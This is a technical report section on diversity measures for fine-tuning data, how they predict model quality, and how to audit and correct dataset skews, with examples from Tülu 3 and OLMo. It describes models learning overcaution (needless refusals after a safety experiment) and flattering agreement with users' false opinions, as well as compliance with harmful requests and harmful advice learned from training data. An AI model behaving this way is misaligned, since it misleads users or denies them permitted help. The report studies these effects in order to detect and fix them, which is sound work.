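Some of the 22 measures are impractical for large datasets. One based on the shortest route through all the examples took more than an hour to compute for 10,000 examples, and computing the minimum spanning tree ran out of memory at 100,000. The Vendi score was still fast to compute at that size.

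The tool's three default measures are mean pairwise distance, the Vendi score and graph entropy. To compute graph entropy, one converts the distances from each example to all the others into shares, takes the entropy of those shares, and adds up the results:

$$G=-\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}\ln p_{ij},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{d(x_i,x_j)}{\sum_{k\neq i}d(x_i,x_k)} .$$

A near-duplicate lowers the score because it makes an example's distances to the others less even. But real datasets differ very little on this score. The maximum for 1,000 texts is $1000\ln 999\approx6{,}907$. News alone scored 6,898.4, and an equally large mix of news, research abstracts, software discussions and video transcripts scored 6,902.2. The Vendi score rose from 90 to 203 between the same two datasets.

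Graph entropy did best when Su, Wegmann and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures. In each series of five datasets, they varied only the number of categories, how evenly the data was split among them, or the number of broader fields they came from. A good measure should put the five datasets in the right order. Six measures did so almost perfectly for all three kinds of change on artificial vectors, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia. On those sentences, graph entropy had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, and the Vendi score had 0.77. Mean pairwise distance, the most commonly used measure, did about half as well on the sentences as on the artificial vectors, and the researchers advise against it. Every measure responded to more than one kind of change, so you can't tell from a higher score whether a dataset has more categories or more evenly sized ones.

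The results also depended on the embedding model, even among models meant to represent meaning. With MiniLM, a small model, mean pairwise distance was poor at detecting changes in either the number of categories or their evenness. With a Qwen3 embedding model, it was reasonable at both. With E5, which is similar in size to the Qwen3 model, it was good for evenness but poor for the number of categories.

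Diversity scores also depend on how much of each example is embedded. Yang and colleagues embedded only the first 256 tokens. If a company put the same 300-token instructions before every request in its data, this method would give every example the same embedding. All the distances between examples would be zero, and the dataset would get the lowest possible Vendi score however varied the requests were.

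## How well diversity measures predict the trained model

A diversity measure is useful to a developer only if datasets with higher scores produce better models. Researchers test this by building many datasets of the same size, training a copy of the same model on each, and checking whether the datasets' scores predict the models' results.

### NovelSum against eleven older measures

Yang and colleagues ran such a test to validate NovelSum. They pooled three general collections (WizardLM, ShareGPT and UltraChat) and built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each. Some were random samples, and others came from methods that favour diversity, such as taking equal numbers from each cluster or repeatedly adding the example farthest from those already chosen. The researchers also made deliberately poor datasets by copying a few examples many times.

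They trained LLaMA-3-8B on each dataset and had GPT-4 grade the models on the chat benchmarks MT-bench and AlpacaEval. A model's performance score is the sum of its two results, each expressed in standard deviations from the average. They repeated the test with Qwen-2.5-7B on 25 datasets. For each diversity measure, the table gives the average of its Pearson and Spearman correlations with performance. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only the rankings.

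| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Partition entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Radius | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Cluster inertia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Log-determinant | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| vocd-D | −0.30 | −0.31 |

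NovelSum had the highest correlation for both models. The two vocabulary measures were not useful predictors, which is expected because they don't compare examples with each other.

### How much the extreme datasets help

These correlations depend heavily on the deliberately poor datasets. The paper's full results for LLaMA-3-8B list 50 runs, plus three reported as excluded from the correlations. Of the 50, 24 used duplicated data, and the most extreme dataset was one example copied 10,000 times. Any measure that detects heavy copying can predict these failures, but a developer could detect the copying with a simple deduplication script.

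The next table shows some of the datasets. The first five are different selections from the same pool.

| Dataset | NovelSum, LLaMA | Performance, LLaMA | NovelSum, Qwen | Performance, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers per cluster | 0.693 | 1.32 | 0.440 | 1.06 |
| Farthest from those chosen | 0.687 | 1.31 | 0.505 | 1.45 |
| Highest facility location | 0.673 | 1.25 | 0.403 | 1.23 |
| Minimum distance between examples | 0.671 | 1.05 | 0.495 | 1.35 |
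| Random | 0.675 | 1.20 | 0.408 | 0.87 |
| ShareGPT only | 0.628 | 0.83 | 0.392 | 0.07 |
| Dolly only | 0.500 | −0.14 | 0.320 | −0.49 |
| 100 examples copied 100 times | 0.461 | −1.35 | 0.309 | −0.43 |

ShareGPT beat Dolly on both diversity and performance, but ChatGPT wrote ShareGPT's responses while Databricks employees wrote Dolly's, and GPT-4's ratings may simply favor ChatGPT's writing. With Qwen, training on 10,000 examples from Dolly gave slightly worse results than training on 100 examples copied 100 times.

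Comparing only the five selections from the same pool is a harder test and closer to the choice a developer faces. Using the averages in the table, NovelSum's Pearson correlation with performance is 0.79 for LLaMA and 0.78 for Qwen. The corresponding correlations are −0.07 and 0.81 for mean pairwise distance, and 0.02 and −0.83 for facility location. Five points are far too few for firm conclusions, but of these three measures only NovelSum had a strong positive correlation with performance for both models.

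This comparison also suggests why facility location predicted results so poorly for Qwen. The two best selections for Qwen kept examples far apart. They took fewer examples from crowded parts of the pool, so they represented it less closely and got the lowest facility location scores of the five. A calculation error may also have contributed. For Qwen, the paper gives 5,000 distinct examples copied twice a higher score (3.57) than 10,000 distinct random examples (3.54), although twice as many distinct examples should cover the pool better.

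NovelSum's correlation of 0.97 also depends on its settings. When Yang and colleagues tried other values on the same LLaMA datasets, the correlation fell to 0.91 without the density factor and to 0.76 with double the density weight. It fell to 0.81 with double the weight on near neighbours and to 0.55 without that weight. If the researchers chose the settings because they worked well on these datasets, 0.97 is too optimistic, and a similar search might have improved some of the older measures. The 0.90 for Qwen is a fairer estimate, although those datasets came from the same sources and the benchmarks were the same.

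### Varied responses helped, varied wording in prompts did not

In *From Macro to Micro*, Li and colleagues controlled diversity directly. They collected 117,000 prompts and had one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron, write new responses to all of them so that response quality would vary less. They then built series of datasets from these, typically in seven steps from the least to the most diverse possible. Each series varied the number of subjects, the number of InsTag-style tags, or the number of different mid-frequency tokens, in either the prompts or the responses.

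They trained Llama 2 7B on each dataset and compared its answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples. A score of 50 means the two were equally good. The table shows how many points the score changed between the least and most diverse datasets, according to the fitted lines.

| What varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects of prompts | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
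| Tags on prompts | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in prompts | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Subjects of responses | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tags on responses | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Tokens in responses | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

More varied tokens in responses improved the trained model, but in prompts they made it worse. Li and colleagues point out that the loss covers only response tokens, so variety in responses affects training directly. They suggest that models learn to follow instructions partly from recurring patterns in prompts, and that rarer tokens would dilute those patterns. Alternatively, selecting prompts for unusual tokens may mostly find odd prompts.

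The correlations with standard measures are harder to interpret. For prompts, self-BLEU had the strongest correlation with performance, at 0.42, which the researchers take as support for diverse prompts. But a higher self-BLEU means more repetition, so unless the researchers reversed the sign, models did better when the prompts were more alike, which would fit the result for tokens.

The average length of responses predicted performance better (0.73) than the entropy of their tokens did (0.58). Longer responses contain a wider variety of tokens, so length could have explained the whole effect of token variety. The researchers therefore built another series in which all responses were close to 500 tokens, and token variety helped about as much as before.

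Two doubts remain about the advantage of varied response tokens. First, the model that wrote the training responses also judged the results, so a dataset could score well by teaching closer imitation of that model. This is less worrying because its verdicts differed from GPT-4 Turbo's only 8% of the time. Second, the advantage did not clearly appear when the researchers counted words instead of tokens, though it should have if a richer vocabulary makes training more robust, as they propose.

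### What diversity predicted about synthetic data

In October 2026, Jiao and Xiong tested diversity measures against a different outcome. They defined the value of a group of synthetic examples as how much adding it to the training data changes a model's loss on a small reference set. They then built groups that drew on between one and 20 clusters but had nearly the same average value when their examples were scored one at a time. The values of whole groups varied much more than those averages, so the averages didn't account for most of the differences between groups.

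Gradient diversity best predicted the gap between a group's real value and that average. Its rank correlation with the gap reached 0.63, compared with at most 0.57 for the compression ratio and 0.48 for the Vendi score, whose correlations both varied widely between settings. Distinct-*n* correlated moderately with the gap on one of the two datasets and had no useful correlation on the other.

This made gradient diversity useful for deciding where to use compute. The researchers measured the real value of only the 20% of groups with the most diverse gradients and used an estimate that needed little compute for the rest. This identified 75% of the best tenth of groups. When they chose which groups to measure by Vendi score instead, they identified 44%, compared with 40% by compression ratio and 20% at random.

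Jiao and Xiong also found that models trained on selected groups did better than models trained on random groups, by about one point on average in reinforcement learning. But they selected the groups by each group's measured value, so the result doesn't show that diverse groups are better training data.

### Selecting for diversity instead of at random

If a measure predicts performance, selecting data to maximize it should beat a random sample. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, tested QDIT, which repeatedly adds the example that most increases a weighted sum of facility location and quality. Facility location depends only on the prompts. The quality scores came from ChatGPT or a reward model.

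They trained LLaMA 7B on selections from five datasets, and Claude 2 compared each model with one trained on all of Alpaca. In the table, 1 means the two models were equally good, and the worst tenth is the 10% of prompts on which the model's answers got the lowest reward scores.

| Source | Average: random | Average: quality only | Average: QDIT | Worst tenth: random | Worst tenth: quality only | Worst tenth: QDIT |
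|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| Mixed | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Alpaca | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Dolly | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Averaged over the five sources, selecting for quality alone raised the score by 0.06 over random selection, and adding diversity raised it by another 0.04. In the worst-scoring tenth, quality added 0.03 and diversity another 0.06. Diversity helped most where the models were weakest, perhaps because a broader dataset more often contains something similar to the test prompt. But QDIT's advantage over random selection comes from both quality and diversity, and performance dropped considerably when quality had a very low weight.

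Yang and colleagues tested facility location, the diversity part of QDIT, on its own. LLaMA-3-8B scored 1.25 when trained on data selected this way, barely above its 1.20 with random selection, while Qwen scored 1.23, compared with 0.87 for random selection. A random set of 10,000 examples had almost the same facility location score as the set chosen to maximize it, so there was little room for improvement.

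Their own method, NovelSelect, repeatedly adds the example with the highest novelty, the quantity that NovelSum adds up. With LLaMA-3-8B, it scored 1.55, compared with 1.20 for random selection and 1.32 for the best other method. That corresponds to 6.47 instead of 6.18 out of 10 on MT-bench and a win rate of 78.1% instead of 75.5% on AlpacaEval, averaged over three runs. The gain is modest, and the researchers report it for only one base model.

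Diversity measures can also rate the same dataset very differently. NovelSelect's dataset worked best and had by far the highest NovelSum, at 0.76. But it scored as less diverse than a random sample on partition entropy (9.23 against 9.80) and facility location (2.73 against 2.99), so a developer relying on either of those measures would have rejected it.

### Why random selection is hard to beat

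Selection methods have done less well in larger comparisons. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six methods that had worked on small datasets, four based on quality or influence and two on diversity. It applied them to OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples, and to about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. Nearly all failed to beat random selection significantly. Methods based on diversity did better than those based on quality, and simply choosing long examples was a more reliable way to improve a weaker base model.

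The size and variety of the pool may partly explain the conflict with earlier successes. *The Harder The Better* (2025) chose about 2,600 examples from Alpaca, a small collection from a single source, and found that filtering clearly beat random selection. One filter can remove a fault common to such a pool, but when a pool mixes mathematics, code and conversation, filtering by a score that suits one subject may discard most of the examples from another.

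Which method performs best can also depend on the benchmark. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared four selection methods with random sampling in more than 60 configurations, using four source datasets. Only DEITA, which combines quality scores with a check for similar examples, consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval, and no method did so across all the benchmarks. The methods' results on AlpacaEval and IFEval were almost uncorrelated for small selections and nearly negatively correlated for larger ones.

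Even changing the amount of data could reverse the ranking of selection methods. Cherry was the best method for choosing 5,000 examples from Dolly but the worst for choosing 10,000. A correlation between diversity and performance on two chat benchmarks at one dataset size may therefore not hold for other abilities or sizes.

Selection also takes compute that a random sample doesn't need. In Diddee and Ippolito's setup, choosing data from Alpaca cost about $34 with DEITA and $111 with Cherry, while training on the whole dataset cost $16. NovelSelect took up to two hours to compute embeddings and about an hour on eight GPUs to choose 10,000 examples, and training on those examples took about another hour. A fairer comparison would give the random sample the same total compute, which is enough to train on about 40,000 examples, though a developer who reuses the embeddings for several selections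 only has to compute them once.

A random sample does well partly because it keeps each kind of example at roughly its original share. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, divided training sets for three question-answering tasks into clusters and measured how far each selection's cluster shares differed from the full set's. They call this coverage, but this report calls it balance, with the full set as the reference distribution. Random selection always stayed closest to the original shares, while five methods that select difficult examples moved away from them.

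Selections whose shares were closer to the full set's also gave better models, with rank correlations of −0.71 to −0.90 between accuracy and the difference in shares. Part of this comes from size, because the selections ranged from 1% to 75% of the data. A larger selection resembles the full set more closely and also gives the model more to learn from.

Pandia and colleagues then tried a simple alternative that divides the data into as many clusters as it needs examples and takes one example from each. It did about as well as random selection on the three question-answering tasks and somewhat better on 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mix, which covers many subjects.

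| Examples selected | MMLU: random | MMLU: one per cluster | BBH: random | BBH: one per cluster | HumanEval: random | HumanEval: one per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.9 | 61.6 | 47.4 | 48.6 | 30.8 | 30.5 |
| 5% | 61.2 | 62.6 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 36.5 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 61.6 | 62.7 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| 15% | 61.9 | 62.1 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| 25% | 61.7 | 62.6 | 48.2 | 48.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

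MMLU tests knowledge, BBH tests reasoning and HumanEval tests programming. Taking one example per cluster scored higher in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in three, but the average gain was under a point on each benchmark. With twice as much data, random selection's programming score fell by more than five points, which shows how noisy such comparisons are.

Random selection reproduces whatever skew the pool has, so a random sample of WildChat contains bot traffic in the same proportions as the full dataset. When the developer knows what the model is for, choosing examples that resemble the intended tasks can work better. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that random selection beat all but two of the methods it tested, but that RDS+, which selects by similarity to sample tasks, beat a balanced random selection at every size. With 326,000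 examples, about 6% of the pool, RDS+ nearly matched training on the whole pool. Counting the compute for selection, RDS+ was worth using only from about that size upwards.

The choice of representation matters here too. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* found that similarity to the target tasks predicted performance consistently only when measured with gradients, and that the gains shrank as the selections grew. *Random Selection Reveals Implicit Knowledge Consensus in Code Generation* examines the narrower choice of which of several correct programs to keep for each problem. Choosing at random was again competitive with maximizing diversity.

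### Ten thousand subjects and one attitude

A dataset can score well on every measure in this section and still teach a harmful habit. For example, a dataset might have 10,000 prompts, each about a different subject and each containing the user's opinion, which is wrong in half of them. An honest version of the dataset would have responses that correct the wrong opinions and agree with the right ones, while a flattering version would have responses that always agree with the user.

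Both versions have an effective number of 10,000 subjects. They also have the same QDIT facility location score, because that score depends only on the prompts. But when the examples are grouped by whether the response agrees, the effective number is 2 for the honest version and 1 for the flattering version.

Embedding the responses as well wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose an embedding bases 99% of similarity on subject and 1% on whether the response agrees with the user. Two examples on different subjects then have a similarity of 0.01 if both responses agree with the user or both disagree, and 0 otherwise. The Vendi score is about 9,703 for the honest version and 9,640 for the flattering one. The most important difference between the datasets changes the score by less than 1%, which a developer would easily mistake for noise. Selecting data to maximize diversity would barely favor the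 honest version.

The flattering version contains no examples of disagreement, so the model would probably become more likely to accept what users say by default. Early vision models learned to say "yes" in the same way, even though their training data covered a great variety of images. Adding more subjects could even spread the habit further, because the model would learn that agreement is right whatever the subject.

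The benchmarks that researchers use to validate diversity measures would probably miss a model's tendency to always agree with users. MT-bench and AlpacaEval consist mostly of requests for explanations, advice and pieces of writing, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, so few of their prompts contain a false opinion for the model to agree with. Similarly, in the safety experiment on Alpaca described earlier, a general test of helpfulness did not reveal that the model had become overcautious.

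## Finding and correcting a specific skew

A dataset in which every response flatters the user can score well on diversity, but a count would reveal the skew. An auditor labels each response by whether it agrees with the user, then compares how often responses agree when the user is right and when the user is wrong. An audit for any other skew works the same way. The auditor chooses an attribute, counts it by source and by kind of prompt, and compares the counts with a reference distribution. The auditor then trains models with and without the suspect examples to find out whether those examples cause the behaviour.

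### An audit of Tülu 3

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) carried out most of these steps on Tülu 3, whose training data are public. They asked the model when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, and it replied that he had not invented it. The attribute to count is therefore a response that denies the question's premise.

Tülu 3's SFT data contain about 940,000 prompts. Around 11,000 come from CoCoNot, a dataset for training models to push back against users, and about 250 of these ask about inventions but assume something false, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The responses rightly deny the false premise. These 250 examples are less than 0.03% of the data, so to find a problem, one has to count denials among questions with this wording rather than over the whole dataset.

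Counting by source revealed another skew. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset, although all the code data make up only about 15% of the prompts. Tülu 3 sometimes writes code that nobody asked for when a prompt uses formal vocabulary. Labelling a whole dataset for such counts is practical. *Fixing It in Post*, which compares Tülu 3's SFT data with another open collection, SmolTalk, annotated every example in both.

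The next step is to choose a reference. If 5% of the people who ask when someone invented something have the wrong inventor, about 5% of the responses to such questions should deny the premise. The reference can differ between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labelled 41,787 examples from three preference datasets, partly by whether the user's claim was valid. Valid claims were more common in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, than in Chatbot Arena. If 70% of the claims in one dataset are valid and 40% in another, honest responses would agree with the user at those same rates, so a higher rate of agreement is not in itself a sign of flattery.

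To test causation, Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of false-invention examples and counterexamples. In the counterexamples, the invention was real and the response answered the question. Removing false-invention examples or adding counterexamples made models deny fewer true facts, and every model still denied more than 90% of the false ones. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot also reduced the wrong denials, so the 250 examples were not the only cause. These models had only been through SFT, and reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen its effects.

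Such tests also need controls for random variation between training runs. In a similar experiment, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained 12 models on each filtered dataset and compared them with models trained after removing the same number of examples at random.

### Finding attributes that nobody thought to count

Murray and colleagues found these skews with two tools. The first, SURF, searches for prompts that trigger a failure the user has described, such as wrongly contradicting someone. It combines up to five prompt attributes (for example, "the query is in Russian"), has a language model write a matching prompt, and has a judge score the tested model's response. Attributes from the highest-scoring prompts are more likely to appear in the next round. The search produced 75 prompts for each model. Tülu 3 wrongly contradicted the user on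 85% of its prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 52%, and Claude Opus 4.5 on 9%. Because SURF looks for bad cases, these percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use.

The second tool, TURF, traces a failure back to the training data:

1. A language model describes every training prompt and every response with ten attributes each. The tool groups the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters.
2. For a bad response, it picks out the attributes most responsible for the failure.
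3. It retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes from the training data.
4. It counts which prompt clusters go with them, and names the attribute of the failing prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

For the unrequested code, the attribute with the most hits was formal and elaborate vocabulary, with 831 out of 1,000. But these are raw counts, so an attribute that is common throughout the dataset could rank first without causing the unrequested code. The result is a hypothesis to test by retraining.

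### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Many of the features correspond to something recognisable, such as mentions of dogs. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the researchers passed documents through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 61,500 labelled features appeared in each. To find unexpected pairings, they scored every pair of features with

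$$\text{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}}{-\ln p_{ij}},$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of documents with each feature and $p_{ij}$ is the share with both. The score is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that only occur together. They then kept the high-scoring pairs whose labels had dissimilar meanings, which removes obvious ones such as "dog" and "pet".

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 documents are in Croatian and all 10 are full of emojis. If no other document has emojis, the score is 1. If 90 others do, the score is 0.5, below the cutoff of 0.6 the researchers used in one of their tests. The method is therefore best at finding pairs of features that are rare elsewhere.

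When Jiang and colleagues planted 10 texts with odd pairings among 990 others, the sparse autoencoder method recovered the pairings. A language model given the same texts found the pairings only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts. In 10,000 examples from Tülu 3's SFT data, the method linked mathematics prompts to the word "hope" in responses, which the language model had missed. Many of those responses contained "I hope it is correct", a phrase that the model generating them had been instructed to use. Tülu 3 had learned to use the phrase too, especially for problems that had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes used it for coding problems of that kind. However, a sparse autoencoder can only find attributes for which it has learned features, and those depend on its own training data.

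Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, adapted the approach to preference data:

1. They embedded the two responses to each prompt, subtracted one embedding from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on the differences.
2. A language model described each feature after seeing five pairs in which it was strong. A second model used the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if those labels correlated significantly with it.
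3. They estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

Across seven datasets, the features predicted people's choices with an average AUC (a measure of ranking accuracy) of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.77 for a fine-tuned reward model. So a few readable features achieved roughly two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The rest could include skews this method misses.

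Preferences also differed between datasets. Responses that complied with violent or illegal requests won 14 percentage points less often in HH-RLHF, while refusals won 31 points less often in Chatbot Arena. A developer who mixes the two datasets is training on contradictory preferences.

A feature's description can be misleading even when it is accurate. In a third dataset, Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The examples suggest that annotators disliked these responses because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, not necessarily because they opposed it. A reward model might still learn to penalize the subject even where it is relevant.

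### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

When a developer already knows which trait to look for, persona vectors offer a quick way to screen data. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery, and Lambert explains that one can extract it automatically from a description of the trait. The screening score for a prompt $x$ with training response $y$ is

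$$s=\mathbf{v}^{\top}\left[\mathbf{a}(x,y)-\mathbf{a}(x,y')\right],$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the persona vector, $\mathbf{a}$ is the activations, and $y'$ is the response the model would have written before training. The subtraction matters because a flattering response teaches little to a model that would have written something equally flattering anyway.

Influence functions estimate the effect of an example more directly. If $\phi$ measures the behaviour, $\ell(z)$ is the loss on example $z$, and $\mathbf{H}$ describes the curvature of the training loss, then giving $z$ slightly more weight changes the behaviour at a rate of about

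$$-\nabla\phi^{\top}\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z).$$

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas by using a persona vector to define $\phi$. The paper also times each method on 1,000 examples. The last column scales those times up to the 940,000 prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data.

| Method | 1,000 examples | 940,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Persona vector, training response only | 57 seconds | 15 hours |
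| Persona vector, with subtraction | 142 seconds | 37 hours |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | 13 days |
| Influence function with persona vector | 1,170 seconds | 13 days |

The researchers then fine-tuned models on datasets that were half harmful and half harmless, removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. The combined method worked best. The quick methods did well when the training data resembled the trait, such as harmful opinions, but were unreliable otherwise. On a dataset of mathematical mistakes, the version without subtraction sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

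Removing the training examples ranked most influential may change the model only slightly, even if the ranking is good. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made it give harmful answers to about 45% of test questions on other subjects. Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference, while removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate only to 40%. Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The ranking was therefore informative, but every example contained bad advice, so the remaining ones still taught the model to give harmful answers. The scores also worked best on the model used to compute them, so a developer can't fully rely on a ranking from a different model.

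Harmful examples are easier to remove when they are a minority. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examined why OLMo 2 7B, after preference tuning, complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused if they included an instruction about format or length. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the new and old responses to 150 such requests. They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the activation difference between the preferred and rejected responses matched that average. This cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model judge. Removing the top 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour more than removing the same number chosen by either alternative, although the alternatives did better for the smallest removals.

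That method needs the trained model. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* instead uses the preference data to predict what a model will learn, and the company reports that these predictions explained 90% of the variation in how training changed the model. In about 260,000 preference pairs used for OLMo models, it found clusters that encouraged invented web links, flattery in reply to nonsensical physics questions, and fan fiction about fish. It also found mentions of goblins that the researchers had planted in the responses, and removed their effect. But the corrections only partly fixed the invented links and the flattery. Goodfire sells the tool, and a set of successful cases doesn't show how many skews the tool misses.

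### What each correction costs

Goodfire's OLMo 2 experiment compares three corrections to the same skew.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects reported |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | none on mathematics, instruction-following or needless refusals |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% | slightly worse at mathematics |
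| Drop four of the 20 models that wrote responses | 84% | no loss in mathematics |

Swapping the labels goes further than removing the pairs because it trains the model on the opposite preference. It also requires more confidence in the ranking, since a wrong swap creates a new error. Dropping a source requires no judgement about individual pairs, but it discards any good examples in that source.

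**Removing near-duplicates** needs little labour, but it can also remove counterexamples, which are useful because they differ from other prompts in only a word or two. "When did Benjamin Franklin invent the lightning rod" and "When did Benjamin Franklin invent the airplane" have 8 and 7 words and share six, so their ROUGE-L score is $2\times6/15=0.8$. The filter from *Self-Instruct*, with its limit of 0.7, would reject whichever came second. Comparing the responses as well as the prompts would avoid this. Deduplication also erases how often people make each request, so a developer who wants to match real use should measure those frequencies first.

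**Limiting the number of examples from one writer or template** works well against repetitive wording. In the earlier example, 5,000 film reviews in one template made up half of the dataset. Keeping only 100 of them raises the effective number of wordings from 141 to about 4,660. This discards 4,900 labelled reviews, which may matter if the model needs to be good at judging reviews. Rewriting the instruction in many different ways would vary the wording while keeping all the reviews.

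**Reweighting** keeps the examples and changes how often the model sees them. A common method is temperature sampling, which draws from source $k$, with $n_k$ examples, with probability

$$q_k=\frac{n_k^{\,1/\tau}}{\sum_j n_j^{\,1/\tau}} .$$

A temperature $\tau$ of 1 keeps the original shares, and higher temperatures make them more equal. With $\tau=2$, each source's share is proportional to the square root of its size. For sources of 90,000, 9,000 and 1,000 examples, the square roots are 300, 94.9 and 31.6, which add up to 426.5.

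| Temperature | Shares | Effective number of sources | Average appearances per example in 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, 9%, 1% | 1.4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 70%, 22%, 7% | 2.2 | 0.8, 2.5, 7.4 |
| infinite | 33%, 33%, 33% | 3 | 0.4, 3.7, 33 |

At a temperature of 2, each example from the smallest source appears about seven times, while at least 19,000 examples from the largest never appear. Weighting the loss instead would keep every example and have the same average effect, but a few heavily weighted examples would make individual updates noisier. Neither method adds new content to the small source, and the model may overfit to it, as Li and colleagues suspected when they reweighted the Tülu 3 data.

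At the same temperature, splitting the 90,000 examples into nine sources of 10,000 would raise their share of the draws from 70% to 88%.

Some methods reweight individual examples. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRIVE* that equal weights let redundant examples dominate, while weighting only for diversity favours outliers. Their method gives unusual examples more weight but penalizes departures from equal weights. Late in training, it also favours examples with a high loss, some of which may be mislabelled.

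**Adding counterexamples** targets the link between a cue and a response, so it can correct a habit without removing the behavior the original examples were meant to teach. Tülu 3 could still learn to reject false inventions when its data also included real ones. But someone has to identify the cue first, and the new examples can overcorrect. For example, adding harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones made models answer a few more harmful requests.

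**Collecting missing kinds of prompt** usually takes more work than any other correction, but it is the only one that can fill a real gap. Suppose a developer wants 500 examples of a request that makes up one in 1,000 conversations. Finding them by reading random conversations would mean reading about 500,000. A classifier that catches 90% of such requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would have to scan about 556,000, but people would need to check only the 6,000 or so that it flagged. The 10% that it misses may well be the most unusually worded, so using the classifier can introduce a new skew. Asking people to write the missing prompts avoids the search, but the instructions they are given need varied examples.

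Developers can also leave the data unchanged. Lambert describes adding a persona vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning, so that the model can fit the data without shifting towards the trait the vector represents. This requires knowing the trait in advance.

### Who chooses the reference distribution

All these corrections move a dataset towards some reference, which the developer usually chooses. Real use has clear advantages as a reference. Developers can measure it, and following it directs effort to what people ask for and limits the influence of the developers' own interests and favourite benchmarks.

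But developers should not always train on what users choose. Movva and colleagues found that many of the refusals that lost on Chatbot Arena were correct refusals of harmful requests. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the right response to only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Reversing the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest signs of a preference against refusals raised that to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other questions. In effect, the researchers replaced the voters' reference with their own. The same kind of change to the site's rankings shifted the ratings of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points.

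Usage logs also leave out people the model serves badly. If a model is poor at Yoruba, Yoruba speakers may stop using it. Their share of the logs then falls, and a developer who follows the logs will include even less Yoruba in the next dataset. Wu notes that less common languages are already greatly underrepresented in pretraining data, so pretraining would do little to make up for the gap.

A developer can protect rare needs and still largely match real use, because protecting rare needs takes little of the data. In a set of 100,000 examples, a developer could reserve 500 for each of 20 rare but important kinds of request and let the other 90,000 follow real use. A subject with 35% of real use would still get at least 31.5% of the examples. For some of the rare kinds, 500 examples would be enough to change the model's behaviour considerably, as they were in the safety experiment on Alpaca.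 The developer would still have to judge which 20 kinds to protect.

Some attributes don't need one reference for everyone. Movva and colleagues estimate that most of Community Alignment's annotators preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but 18% preferred paragraphs. When the researchers adjusted for this one preference, using up to 16 conversations per person, their predictions of individual choices became slightly more accurate. They adjusted only for formatting because adapting to people's political views could create echo chambers.
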